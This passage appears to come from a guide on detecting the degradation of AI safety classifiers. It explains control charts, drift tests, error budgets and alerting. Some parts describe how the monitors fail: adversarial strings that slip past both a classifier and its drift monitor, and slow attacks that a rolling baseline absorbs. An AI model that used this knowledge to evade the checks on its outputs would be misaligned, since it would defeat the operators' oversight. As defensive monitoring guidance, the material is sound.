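The catch rate on seeded tests, check coverage and the flag count all vary from day to day even when the safeguard has not changed, so an operator needs a rule for deciding which changes deserve an alert. Any rule that is made more sensitive will detect real failures sooner but also raise more false alarms.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. A chart with an average run length of 370 that the operator checks once a day raises about one false alarm a year. If every check has the same chance of a false alarm, there is a 24% chance of at least one within the first 100 days.

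*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a paper on the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, explains that no rule with a given average run length has the shortest expected delay for every time of change. For example, a rule that is very sensitive in its first week could catch an early failure quickly, but it would have to be less sensitive later to keep the same average run length. Lorden therefore compared rules by their worst-case expected delay. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) also considers changes that come long after the rule has begun to raise false alarms, which is closer to the situation of a safeguard that runs for years.

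### A fixed three-sigma limit

Most rules start by converting each observation x into a z-score, the number of standard deviations (σ) by which it differs from its normal mean μ:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

The three-sigma rule raises an alarm when z is above 3 or below −3. If the values follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them fall outside these limits by chance, which gives an average run length of 370. In the earlier example of 200 seeded tests a day, a safeguard with a 95% catch rate misses 10 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The upper limit is 10 + 3 × 3.1 = 19.3, so 20 or more misses in a day trigger an alarm.

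Engineers call a graph with such limits a Shewhart chart. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, this chart has the highest probability of detecting a change at the moment it occurs, for a given level of false alarms. However, it uses only the latest observation. Ten days in a row with 15 misses each would be overwhelming evidence of a problem, but the chart would never raise an alarm because no single day reaches 20.

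### Rules that use earlier observations

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines each new observation with the previous average:

E_t = λ × z_t + (1 − λ) × E_(t−1)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old observations lose weight. With λ = 0.2, today's observation has a weight of 0.2, yesterday's 0.16 and the one from a week ago 0.04. The average varies less than single observations do, so its limits are narrower. After the first few observations they are ±L × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ)), where L corresponds to the 3 in the three-sigma rule. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limits are ±0.98.

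The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess over a small allowance k:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running sum S exceeds a limit h. Each step adds the standardized metric z to S and subtracts an allowance k. While nothing has changed, z averages 0 and the allowance keeps pulling S back to zero. If the mean of z rises above k, S climbs. Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to detect quickly, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

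In this invented series, the catch rate falls from 95% to 93% on day 6, which raises the expected number of misses from 10 to 14. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | Misses | z | EWMA (limit 0.98) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.32 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.97 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 1.29 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
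| 7 | 13 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.94 | 0.69 | 2.70 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.61 | 0.87 | 3.96 |
| 11 | 14 | 1.29 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| 12 | 17 | 2.26 | 1.21 (alarm) | 6.51 (alarm) |

On day 8, for example, the EWMA is 0.2 × 1.94 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.69, and the CUSUM is 1.26 + 1.94 − 0.5 = 2.70. Both raise an alarm on day 12, the seventh day of the degradation. The three-sigma rule never raises one, because the highest z-score is 2.26.

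The CUSUM also helps to date the change. It was last at zero on day 5, so the problem probably began on day 6. The operator can estimate the new mean by dividing the sum by the seven days since day 5, adding back the allowance and converting to misses: 10 + 3.1 × (0.5 + 6.51 ÷ 7) = 14.4 misses, a catch rate of about 92.8%.

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, gives the average number of observations before each rule raises an alarm:

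| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-sigma | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

These figures are for charts that detect both rises and falls, which requires a second sum in the CUSUM to track falls. The EWMA and the CUSUM detect a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma rule and raise fewer false alarms. The three-sigma rule is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more. To catch both sudden outages and slow decline, an operator can run the three-sigma rule alongside a CUSUM or use an EWMA with λ = 0.4. This EWMA has the same average run length as the three-sigma rule and takes 12.7 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation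 and 1.95 to detect a shift of three.

The textbook also describes restarting a CUSUM at h ÷ 2 instead of zero after a repair, so that it raises an alarm sooner if the fix did not work. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average run length falls only from 465 to 430.

Alternatively, the operator can let the sum continue after an alarm to see when the problem ends. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) recommends capping the sum in this case, because a sum that has climbed high takes a long time to come down. In its example, the process is faulty from observation 20 to 60. A chart with an alarm limit of 5 and a ceiling of 10 signals from observation 33 to 66, while one without a ceiling signals until observation 86.

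### Comparing whole distributions of scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares all the scores in a recent window with a frozen reference, a set of scores that the operator collected earlier and does not update. Let F(x) be the share of scores at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

With invented figures for three values of x:

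| Score x | Reference: share at or below x | Window: share at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

If no other value of x gives a larger gap, D is 0.21. The test can detect changes that leave the mean unchanged, such as half of the scores at 0.2 moving to 0.1 and the other half to 0.3.

The test is much less useful for changes that affect only a small share of traffic. Suppose a share q of the window comes from a new kind of traffic with distribution G, and the rest still follows the reference. Apart from chance variation, the gap at any score is q × |G(x) − F_reference(x)|, which cannot exceed q. With an alarm limit of 0.2, about a fifth of the traffic has to change before the test reliably responds. Harmful exchanges make up 0.01% of traffic in the invented chat service, so they could move D by at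 most 0.0001, whatever their scores.

The test therefore suits sudden changes that affect much of the traffic. It can also detect a slow change, because the reference stays fixed while the window moves away from it, but only once the difference is large. In one of Leong's experiments, the average delay rose from 94 exchanges to 210 when the same change took 200 exchanges to complete instead of 50.

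Safety classifiers often give many exchanges nearly identical scores close to 0, and software has to count these ties correctly. An error in an earlier version of Leong's program inflated D when scores were tied. Comparing a set of scores with itself is a simple check for this error, because D should then be exactly 0.

### Repeated looks and many charts

The false-alarm rate of 0.27% at three sigma applies to one check of one chart. An operator who checks 50 charts every hour makes 1,200 comparisons a day. That produces an average of 1,200 × 0.0027 = 3.2 false alarms a day, and a day without any would be rare.

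The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable probability of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. For a 5% chance of any false alarm among 50 charts, each chart is allowed a 0.1% chance, which widens its limits from 3 to 3.29 standard deviations. But the 5% applies to each hourly check, so over 24 hours an average of about 1.2 checks would still produce false alarms.

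To get one false alarm a week, the operator has to count every check of every chart. With 8,400 comparisons a week, each can have a false-alarm probability of 1 ÷ 8,400, which requires limits of 3.85 standard deviations. The wider limits increase the average detection delay from 2 checks to 5 for a shift of three standard deviations, and from 44 checks to about 460 for a shift of one.

The Bonferroni correction works however the charts are related. The Šidák correction, which Leong's software uses when it runs two detectors together, sets the level for each of m charts at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), where α is the acceptable overall probability. It assumes that the charts are independent, which is unlikely when they all describe the same safeguard. With 50 charts and α = 5%, the Šidák correction allows 0.103% per chart instead of 0.1%, so the operator gains almost nothing by assuming independence.

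*Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* applies a less strict correction to many charts. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms. The standard procedure converts each chart's reading into a p-value, the probability of a reading at least that extreme when nothing has changed. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than its rank times q ÷ m, where q is the permitted rate. The chart with that p-value and all charts ranked before it raise an alarm. With 50 charts and q = 10%, a single failing chart needs a p-value of 0.002 or less to raise an alarm, but if ten charts fail together, each needs only 0.02 or less.

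Controlling the false discovery rate suits an operator who wants to know which customers or languages an outage has affected. It is a poor way to limit false alarms when nothing has changed, because every alarm is then false, and a false discovery rate of 10% allows one or more false alarms in up to 10% of checks. With hourly checks, that is up to 2.4 checks a day on average.

Formulas that assume independent checks can also be inaccurate for rolling windows. If an operator checks the last 24 hours of data every hour, successive checks share 23 hours of data, so false alarms tend to cluster. Leong avoids this problem by simulation. The program runs 50 streams of unchanged traffic through the detector, records the highest value of D in each, and sets the limit at the 97th percentile of those maxima. This limit accounts for the overlap between windows and for every check within a stream.

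The resulting limit is valid only for streams of similar length. Leong's streams were at most 500 exchanges long, and the method is designed to limit false alarms to about 3% of streams. The invented service handles the equivalent of 2,000 such streams a day, so a detector running on all its traffic with this limit would raise around 60 false alarms a day. An operator who wants only one false alarm a month has to simulate months of traffic or use a rule whose guarantee does not depend on stream length.

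### Tests that are valid at every moment

Betting tests provide such a guarantee. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each observation, that the safeguard has become worse. The odds are fair if nothing has changed. After an observation T with a normal mean of μ₀, the wealth becomes:

W_t = W_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t × (T_t − μ₀))

Here λ_t is the size of the bet. By Ville's inequality, a bettor in a fair game who starts with a wealth of 1 and can't go into debt has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1 ÷ α. If the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs and however often the operator checks the results.

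For seeded tests, T can be 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, with μ₀ = 0.05. A bet of λ = 1.05 doubles the wealth after a miss and reduces it by about 5% after a catch. If the miss rate is still 5%, the gains and losses average out. If the miss rate rises to 10%, the wealth grows by about 2% per test and reaches 20 after roughly 145 tests, which is less than a day at 200 tests a day.

This calculation assumes that the safeguard fails at the start. If it works normally for 30 days first, the bettor's wealth shrinks to about 10⁻⁴³ and takes another 25 days to reach 20 after the miss rate doubles. To avoid this delay, the operator can reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The logarithm of the wealth then behaves like a CUSUM, which also restarts from zero.

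With resets, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the guarantee applies to the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm. Raising an alarm when wealth reaches 1 ÷ α gives an average run length of at least 1 ÷ α observations. A threshold of 10,000 therefore gives an average of at least 10,000 tests, or 50 days, between false alarms, and detects a doubling of the miss rate in about 450 tests. *E-detectors* (2022) generalises this construction, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the resulting methods as the first with a proven limit on false alarms for many problems in which the shape of the data's distribution is unknown.

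A related tool is the confidence sequence, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value only at one time chosen in advance. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) proposes a method that starts a new confidence sequence at each observation and raises an alarm when no single value lies within all of them. This again gives an average run length of at least 1 ÷ α.

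*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method that needs only two confidence sequences, one running forwards from the first observation and one running backwards from the latest. If the forward sequence puts the miss rate between 3% and 6% and the backward one puts it between 8% and 14%, the ranges don't overlap, so the rate has changed. Unlike the bet above, this method doesn't require the operator to know the normal miss rate.

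All these guarantees depend on assumptions. The betting test requires that observations stay within known limits, that each bet is chosen before the observation, and that each observation's expected value equals μ₀ whatever happened earlier. Seeded tests can meet the last condition if a script draws them at random from a fixed pool. Live traffic usually doesn't meet it, because scores may differ between day and night even if the safeguard is working.

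The normal mean also has to be accurate. In Leong's simulations, a betting test raised false alarms in 0.0–0.8% of 500-exchange streams when it used the exact mean, 1.0–4.5% when it used an estimate from 500 scores, and 0.2–2.2% when it used an estimate from 2,000 scores. These rates are below the 5% target, but the streams were short. If the assumed mean is even slightly wrong, a test that runs long enough can accumulate evidence against it and raise a false alarm.

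Small programming errors can also void the guarantee. One version of Leong's software, which produced none of the reported results, set the size of each bet using the observation being bet on. In a simulated fair game, this version raised false alarms in 40% of streams, compared with 0.7% after the correction.

Betting tests are also somewhat slower to detect a change. Leong gave a betting test and a KS test the same reference information and ran both on 120 streams in which the traffic changed abruptly. Both detected every change, but the KS test took 27.5 exchanges on average and the betting test took 35.7.

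### Leong's drift experiments

Leong's main experiment tested the KS rule on four safety classifiers: two small ones based on the language model DeBERTa, and two large ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five new kinds: reworded harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a mix of English and other languages spoken in Singapore), long texts with a harmful passage inside, known jailbreaks, and harmful requests with a string of characters optimised to fool a classifier. With 20 random orderings and two window sizes, this made 800 runs.

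The KS rule passed 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). To pass, it had to raise its first alarm after the change and raise none on a matching stream with no change. It raised an alarm in every run, so all 106 failures were false alarms rather than missed changes. False-alarm rates on the unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. These rates may be higher on new data, because Leong set the limits using some of the prompts in the unchanged streams.

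The mean delay was 39.7 exchanges with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. It also varied by classifier and traffic, from 23.5 exchanges for the main DeBERTa classifier on known jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on Singlish. Reworded requests were quick to detect with DeBERTa and slow with Llama Guard, while the reverse was true for the optimised strings. An operator should therefore test the alarm limits separately for each classifier.

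The delays are short largely because the test was easy. Traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point, so after 40 exchanges the new prompts already filled 40% of the 100-exchange window. The experiment also measures changes in scores rather than lost accuracy, so a classifier that correctly gives the new harmful prompts high scores will still trigger the alarm.

A classifier's scores may not change when it fails. Leong ran the same monitor on 22 harmful prompts whose optimised strings had fooled the main DeBERTa classifier. DeBERTa gave most of them scores around 0.01, much like harmless prompts, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. With so few prompts, a KS test would have struggled to detect even a clear change in scores, but a larger number of attacks that score like harmless prompts would be just as hard to detect.

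One of the five kinds of traffic was also flawed. The software cut every text off after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long examples. The monitor detected the unusual wrapping rather than the harmful passage. Leong, the sole author, discloses this and lists nineteen corrections to an earlier version of the paper, some of which withdraw results.

A separate simulation tested slower contamination, in which a constant share of the traffic was harmful. These are the smallest shares that each rule detected in at least 80% of streams:

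| Rule | Smallest share detected | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 exchanges | 1,421 exchanges (55% of streams detected) |
| EWMA (λ = 0.05) | 4% | 917 exchanges | 97 exchanges |
| CUSUM (k = 0.5) | 4% | 931 exchanges | 88 exchanges |

The difference arises because high-scoring prompts affect the CUSUM more than the KS statistic, D. DeBERTa's scores for harmless prompts were mostly close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.087, so a harmful prompt that scores 0.9 is about ten standard deviations above a typical harmless one. It adds nearly ten to the CUSUM, but in a window of 100 it can raise D by at most 0.01. Such prompts also affect the CUSUM for longer, while they stop affecting D when they leave the window.

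The simulation favours all three rules because they started when the contamination began. It also used artificial scores for only one classifier, with 20 contaminated streams for each share. False-alarm rates differed slightly, at 8% for the KS test, 6% for the CUSUM and 4% for the EWMA. Even a share of 4% would be 40,000 harmful exchanges a day in the invented service, 400 times its normal number.

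Ordinary variety in harmless traffic is a bigger problem. Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversation, computer code and creative writing. The KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because its limit had been set on more uniform traffic. A new limit based on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. The real problem may be worse, because Leong had first removed every prompt that scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing prompts.

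The evidence on the CUSUM conflicts. Its false-alarm rate rose to almost 100% in one run of this experiment, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run that was nominally the same. Leong does not reconcile the two results or claim that the CUSUM handles mixed traffic. A small shift in harmless traffic is enough to cause the first kind of failure. With k = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.087, the sum climbs indefinitely if the mean score of harmless traffic is more than 0.044 above the baseline. The 4% result is therefore a reason to try a CUSUM on recorded traffic from the service, but it is not evidence that the same settings would work there.

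### Choosing and refreshing the baseline

Each of these rules compares new data with a baseline, such as the mean and standard deviation during normal operation or a fixed set of past scores. The operator should take the baseline from a period in which seeded tests and audits showed that the safeguard was working, because otherwise an undetected fault could be treated as normal. The period should also cover the usual variation in traffic, which for most services means several full weeks. If weekends differ from weekdays, using a separate baseline for each prevents false alarms every weekend.

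A baseline with too little data can cause false alarms or hide real changes. When an operator estimates the standard deviation from a sample, the estimate is too low about half the time, which makes the alarm limits too narrow. If the estimate is 10% too low, limits meant to be three standard deviations from the mean are only 2.7 away, and the average run length (the average number of observations until a false alarm) drops from 370 to 144.

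*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends wider limits to allow for this estimation error, following a method by Gandy and Kvaløy. The method repeatedly draws new samples from the baseline data to measure how much the estimates vary, then sets limits that achieve the desired average run length with 90% probability. In an example with 100 baseline observations, the EWMA limit multiplier L rises from 2.938 to 3.384. According to the textbook, the wider limits only slightly increase the delay in detecting real changes.

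A larger reference set improves detection with the KS test. In one of Leong's experiments, harmful prompts gradually rose to 30% of traffic. With a reference set of 100 scores, the alarm limit was 0.292 and the test detected 4 of 10 changes. With 500 scores, the limit fell to 0.187 and the test detected all 10.

Even a good baseline goes out of date over months as the product and its users change. A system can respond by using a rolling baseline, which it recalculates from recent data. Leong recommends this for long deployments in which harmless traffic drifts, but the paper's main experiments used a frozen baseline, and it does not compare the two under gradual drift.

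A rolling baseline can miss a slow failure because the baseline shifts along with the metric, a problem that also arises when comparing a short window with a long one. Suppose the seeded catch rate starts at 95% and falls by 0.2 percentage points a week, with 1,400 tests a week. Each new week is less than one standard error below the average of the previous four, so a three-sigma rule may not raise an alarm all year, while the catch rate falls to below 85%. With a frozen baseline of 95%, the gap exceeds three standard errors in about the ninth week. An attacker can exploit a rolling baseline by increasing the number of unusual requests slowly enough for the baseline to follow.

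Whether to freeze or update a baseline depends on the metric. The seeded catch rate and check coverage should stay close to fixed values whoever uses the service, so the operator should either freeze their baselines or replace them with limits based on tolerated harm. The flag count, rolling confidence and score distribution depend on the traffic, so their baselines need occasional updates.

The operator should make each update deliberately, after a known change such as a product launch or a new model version. When the chatbot from the earlier example opens in Brazil, its score distribution will change and the KS test will raise an alarm. Before accepting the new distribution as normal, the operator should run seeded tests in Portuguese and have people review a sample of the new traffic. If the catch rate is too low, the classifier needs work. Otherwise, the operator can collect a new baseline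 over the next few weeks and keep the old one for comparison.

New seeded examples also require a new baseline, because harder examples increase the number of misses even when the safeguard has not changed. As with a new detector version, the operator can run the old and new pools side by side for a few weeks to see how much of the increase comes from the examples.

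## From a tolerated failure rate to alert levels and responses

A statistical rule can show that a metric has changed, but not whether the change matters. A limit of three standard deviations depends on how much the metric normally varies, not on how much harm a failure causes. The alternative is to decide what failure rate is tolerable and derive the alert threshold from that rate.

### Unusual and intolerable values

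Suppose the operator of the invented chat service decides that at most 0.1% of exchanges may go unchecked, or 1,000 of the million exchanges a day. A day's count can then be unusual, intolerable, both or neither:

| Unchecked exchanges | Unusual | Intolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Normally 100, today 105 | No | No |
| Normally 100, today 500 | Yes | No |
| Normally 1,500, today 1,510 | No | Yes |
| Normally 100, today 5,000 | Yes | Yes |

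If checks fail independently, a normal count of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, so 500 is 40 standard deviations above normal even though it is only half the tolerated number. If the normal count is 1,500, the fault has existed since launch and is part of the baseline, so no statistical rule will raise an alarm about it.

A dashboard needs both a statistical limit and a harm-based one. The statistical limit helps operators catch faults while they are small, which matters because whatever raised the count from 100 to 500 may raise it to 5,000 next week. The harm-based limit helps them catch chronic faults, and it stays the same when they update the baseline. Operators need to explain a value that crosses the statistical limit. If a value crosses the harm-based limit, they need to reduce the harm even if they already know the cause.

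The operator also has to choose between a tolerated rate and a tolerated number. If traffic doubles, a limit of 0.1% allows 2,000 unchecked exchanges a day instead of 1,000. A rate suits coverage, which measures how well the system works. For misses, a fixed number is usually better, because a service that doubles in size at the same catch rate does twice as much harm.

### Error budgets and burn rates

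Google developed a standard way to turn a tolerated failure rate into alerts as part of site reliability engineering, its approach to running large online services. *Introduction*, a chapter of Google's book on the subject, defines the error budget as one minus the reliability target. If the target is to check 99.9% of exchanges, the budget is 0.1%, or 30,000 of the invented service's 30 million exchanges in 30 days. *Introduction* argues that 100% is the wrong target for almost everything, because users can't tell it from 99.999% and closing that gap takes enormous effort. It treats the choice of target as a product decision rather than a technical one.

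The burn rate measures how fast a service is using up its budget:

burn rate = observed failure rate ÷ permitted failure rate

share of budget used = burn rate × length of window ÷ length of budget period

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, or 720 hours. A burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 14.4 × 1 ÷ 720 = 2% of it. At that rate, about 600 of the invented service's roughly 41,700 exchanges in that hour (1.44%) go unchecked. If the check stops completely, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget runs out in 43 minutes.

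Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service level objectives, or reliability targets) explains why simpler rules fail. An alert that fires whenever the failure rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1% could fire 144 times a day while the service still meets its target. Requiring the rate to stay high for an hour prevents these alerts, but a total outage would then use about 140% of the monthly failure budget before anyone received a warning. Repeated short outages might never trigger such a rule, because the timer restarts whenever the service recovers.

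Google instead recommends four pairs of windows as a starting point. An alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds the limit in both windows of a pair. The last two columns apply these limits to the invented service's coverage:

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used | Response | Unchecked share | Unchecked exchanges in long window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page | 1.44% | 600 |
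| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page | 0.6% | 1,500 |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Ticket | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket | 0.1% | 3,000 |

A page interrupts the on-call engineer immediately. A ticket waits until the next working day, because the budget will last until then. Anything that needs neither goes into a log that people read only when they are investigating.

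The long window ensures that the failure is large enough to matter, and the short window ensures that it is still happening. If the check stops completely for two minutes, the one-hour average passes 1.44% after 52 seconds and the engineer gets a page. The alert ends about five minutes after the repair. Without the short window, it would stay on for about an hour, because the outage would still be in the average.

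These rules work well for coverage because the operator can count every unchecked exchange. If 18.38% of checks dropped out, as in the Project Iris load test, the burn rate would be 184. The engineer would get a page within five minutes, and the budget would last just under four hours.

### A budget for misses

Suppose the operator tolerates 300 misses in 30 days, or 10 a day. At launch, the invented service misses 5 a day, for a burn rate of 0.5. After the catch rate falls to 50%, it misses 50 a day, for a burn rate of 5, and uses up the 300 tolerated misses in 6 days.

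Google's burn rates fit this budget badly. A burn rate of 14.4 would mean 6 misses in an hour, but users send only about 4 harmful requests an hour, so the most urgent alert could not normally fire even if the safeguard caught nothing. Google describes the same problem for a service with a reliability target of 90%, where an hour of total failure uses only 1.4% of the budget. If the invented safeguard failed completely, the six-hour rule would page someone after about three and a half hours. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the three-day rule would be expected to open a ticket after about 8 hours, and someone would read it the next working day. That is too slow if the misses include weapons instructions. The operator could instead page someone when the burn rate over six hours reaches 3, which would take a little over three hours at that catch rate.

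These times also assume that the operator can see misses as they happen, but it has to estimate them from seeded tests. If the true catch rate is 90%, the burn rate is exactly 1. With 200 seeded tests a day, one day's estimate of the catch rate could easily fall anywhere from 86% to 94%, which corresponds to burn rates from 1.4 down to 0.6. A week of tests narrows the burn rate to between about 0.8 and 1.2. An hour contains only eight tests, so a one-hour window for misses is useless.

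Low counts make the estimates even less stable when they come from audits. A single miss in a random sample of 1,000 exchanges scales up to 1,000 misses that day, more than three times the monthly budget, while a day without a find gives an estimate of zero. Google gives a similar example for a service that gets 10 requests an hour with a target of 99.9%. One failed request is a failure rate of 10% for that hour, which is a burn rate of 100 and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. (Google's text gives the burn rate as 1,000, which does not fit its other figures.)

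Google's suggested remedies include combining small services into one group and generating artificial traffic. Google warns that if a fault affects real users but not the artificial requests, the successful artificial requests hide it. Seeded tests are a form of artificial traffic and carry the same risk, so the operator should count confirmed real misses against the budget even when the test results look good.

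### When a budget is the wrong idea

Google encourages developers to use their error budget to launch features faster, and describes an outage as an expected part of innovation. This makes sense for failed page loads, but nobody should plan to let some nerve-agent instructions through in order to launch a product faster. The chapter makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

A single budget also treats all misses alike. If 299 of the month's misses are insults and one is a working recipe for a chemical weapon, the service is within its limit of 300. The operator should at least set a separate budget for each severity level. For catastrophic harm, a single confirmed miss should trigger a response. The response should include searching the logs for similar exchanges, because the attacker has probably used the same method more than once.

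This rule doesn't make misses impossible, and it works only if someone finds the first one. Prevention therefore matters more than alerts for these harms. Google reaches a similar conclusion about services with a 99.999% availability target. A total outage uses up their monthly budget in 26 seconds, before most monitoring systems can warn anyone, so engineers have to make one extremely unlikely. For example, they can release a change to 1% of users first, so that if it fails completely, it takes 43 minutes to use up the budget. A safeguard's operator can release new versions the same way.

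### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

Where harm can be given a price, the operator can compare the costs of false alarms and slow detection directly:

expected yearly cost = false alarms × cost of each + failures × detection delay × cost per undetected hour

Suppose a chart is checked every hour, a false alarm costs $500 in staff time, and the safeguard fails four times a year. Each failure shifts the metric by three standard deviations. The last two columns show the total yearly cost for two prices of an undetected hour:

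| Limit (standard deviations) | False alarms a year | Mean delay (hours) | Cost at $2,000 an hour | Cost at $20,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 109 | 1.4 | $66,000 | $170,000 |
| 2.75 | 52 | 1.7 | $39,000 | **$160,000** |
| 3 | 24 | 2.0 | $28,000 | $172,000 |
| 3.25 | 10 | 2.5 | **$25,000** | $204,000 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 3.2 | $28,000 | $261,000 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6.3 | $51,000 | $505,000 |

When the harm from an undetected hour rises tenfold, the limit with the lowest overall loss in the table moves only from 3.25 to 2.75. A rough estimate of the harm is therefore enough to choose a reasonable limit, which matters because a precise one is rarely available.

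Operators can also run the calculation in reverse to check limits already in use. Moving the limit from 3.5 to 4 saves about $1,760 a year in false alarms and adds about 12 hours of undetected failure. An operator who prefers 4 is implicitly treating an hour of undetected failure as costing less than about $144. Few people would defend that figure for a safeguard against weapons instructions, but an operator may have chosen it without noticing.

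A team may be too small to handle the alarms that the cheapest limit produces. With 50 such charts, a limit of 2.75 produces about 7 false alarms a day, and a limit of 3.25 produces 1.4. Google's rule is that an engineer should handle at most two events per 8-to-12-hour shift, which leaves time to repair the fault and write up what happened. Under that rule, two 12-hour shifts can handle four events a day, counting both real problems and false alarms. An operator who needs the limit of 2.75 has to hire more people or watch fewer charts.

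The formula assumes that every false alarm costs $500. If false alarms also make people slower to respond to real ones, the hundredth false alarm does more harm than the first.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have measured this effect, known as alarm fatigue, because their bedside monitors sound constantly. Staff who hear many false or unimportant alarms begin to ignore them and miss critical ones. UNC School of Nursing's *Modern monitoring systems contribute to alarm fatigue in hospitals* reports a study that counted more than 2.5 million alarms in one month. In one case that drew national attention in the United States, a patient died despite several alarms for a low heart rate.

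HealthDay describes a study that used video of 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were critical, about one in 235. Nurses responded to the critical alarms in about a minute on average, but took 10.4 minutes or more to respond to half of all alarms. Nearly all the alarms were valid, meaning the monitor had measured correctly, so better sensors would not have helped much. Similarly, an alert about 500 unchecked exchanges on a service that tolerates 1,000 can be statistically correct and still need no urgent action.

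The nurses were evidently good at recognising the alarms that mattered. An engineer can do the same only if the alert contains enough information, such as the size of the change, the affected customers and the most recent software update.

Observers have also found that nurses respond more slowly after a run of alarms that needed no action, as alarm fatigue would predict. Workload may explain part of this. In the Philadelphia study, nurses with one patient responded faster than those with several, and response times grew slightly with each hour of a shift.

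Reducing the number of alarms does not necessarily speed up responses. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that a hospital project cut alarms by over 70%, from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but response times had not improved four months later. The remaining alarms may have been no more likely to matter than before, so nurses had no reason to treat them differently.

These results come from bedside care and may not apply exactly to engineers who monitor software, but they suggest that an operator should track the number of alerts and also the share that led to action and how long people took to respond. If only one alert in 235 needs a response, halving the total at random leaves that share unchanged.

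### Opening and closing an alert

A metric that hovers around its limit can trigger several alerts about one fault. Suppose an alert opens when coverage falls below 99% and closes when coverage rises above 99%. Readings of 98.9%, 99.1%, 98.8%, 99.2% and 98.9% would open it three times. If the alert closed only when coverage rose above 99.5%, the same readings would produce one continuous alert.

Closing an alert about the catch rate should require evidence that the safeguard has recovered. In the earlier example, 20 misses among 200 seeded tests trigger an alarm. The operator could close the alert when a new set of 200 tests has at most 12 misses. A safeguard that has returned to a 95% catch rate would pass about 80% of the time, and one still at 90% would pass only about 3% of the time. If the limit for closing were 19 misses, a safeguard still at 90% would pass almost half the time.

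The closing level should not be so strict that alerts stay open for weeks. Google warns that long reset times cause confusion and lead people to ignore problems. An open alert can also hide a second fault in the same metric.

### Responses fixed in advance

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it knows what to do. Google found that engineers with a written playbook repaired faults about three times as fast as those who improvised. Deciding in advance also prevents a team from reinterpreting its limits when a response would delay a launch. A plan for the invented service might look like this:

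| Response | When to use it | What it does not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any unusual value | Harm continues in the meantime |
| Tighten the blocking threshold | Harmful exchanges score just below it | Misses with very low scores |
| Restrict a feature | Failures come from one feature, such as file uploads | The same attack through another feature |
| Roll back | The failure began with an update | New attacks on an unchanged system |
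| Stop the service | The check is not running, or catastrophic misses continue | Users lose the service |

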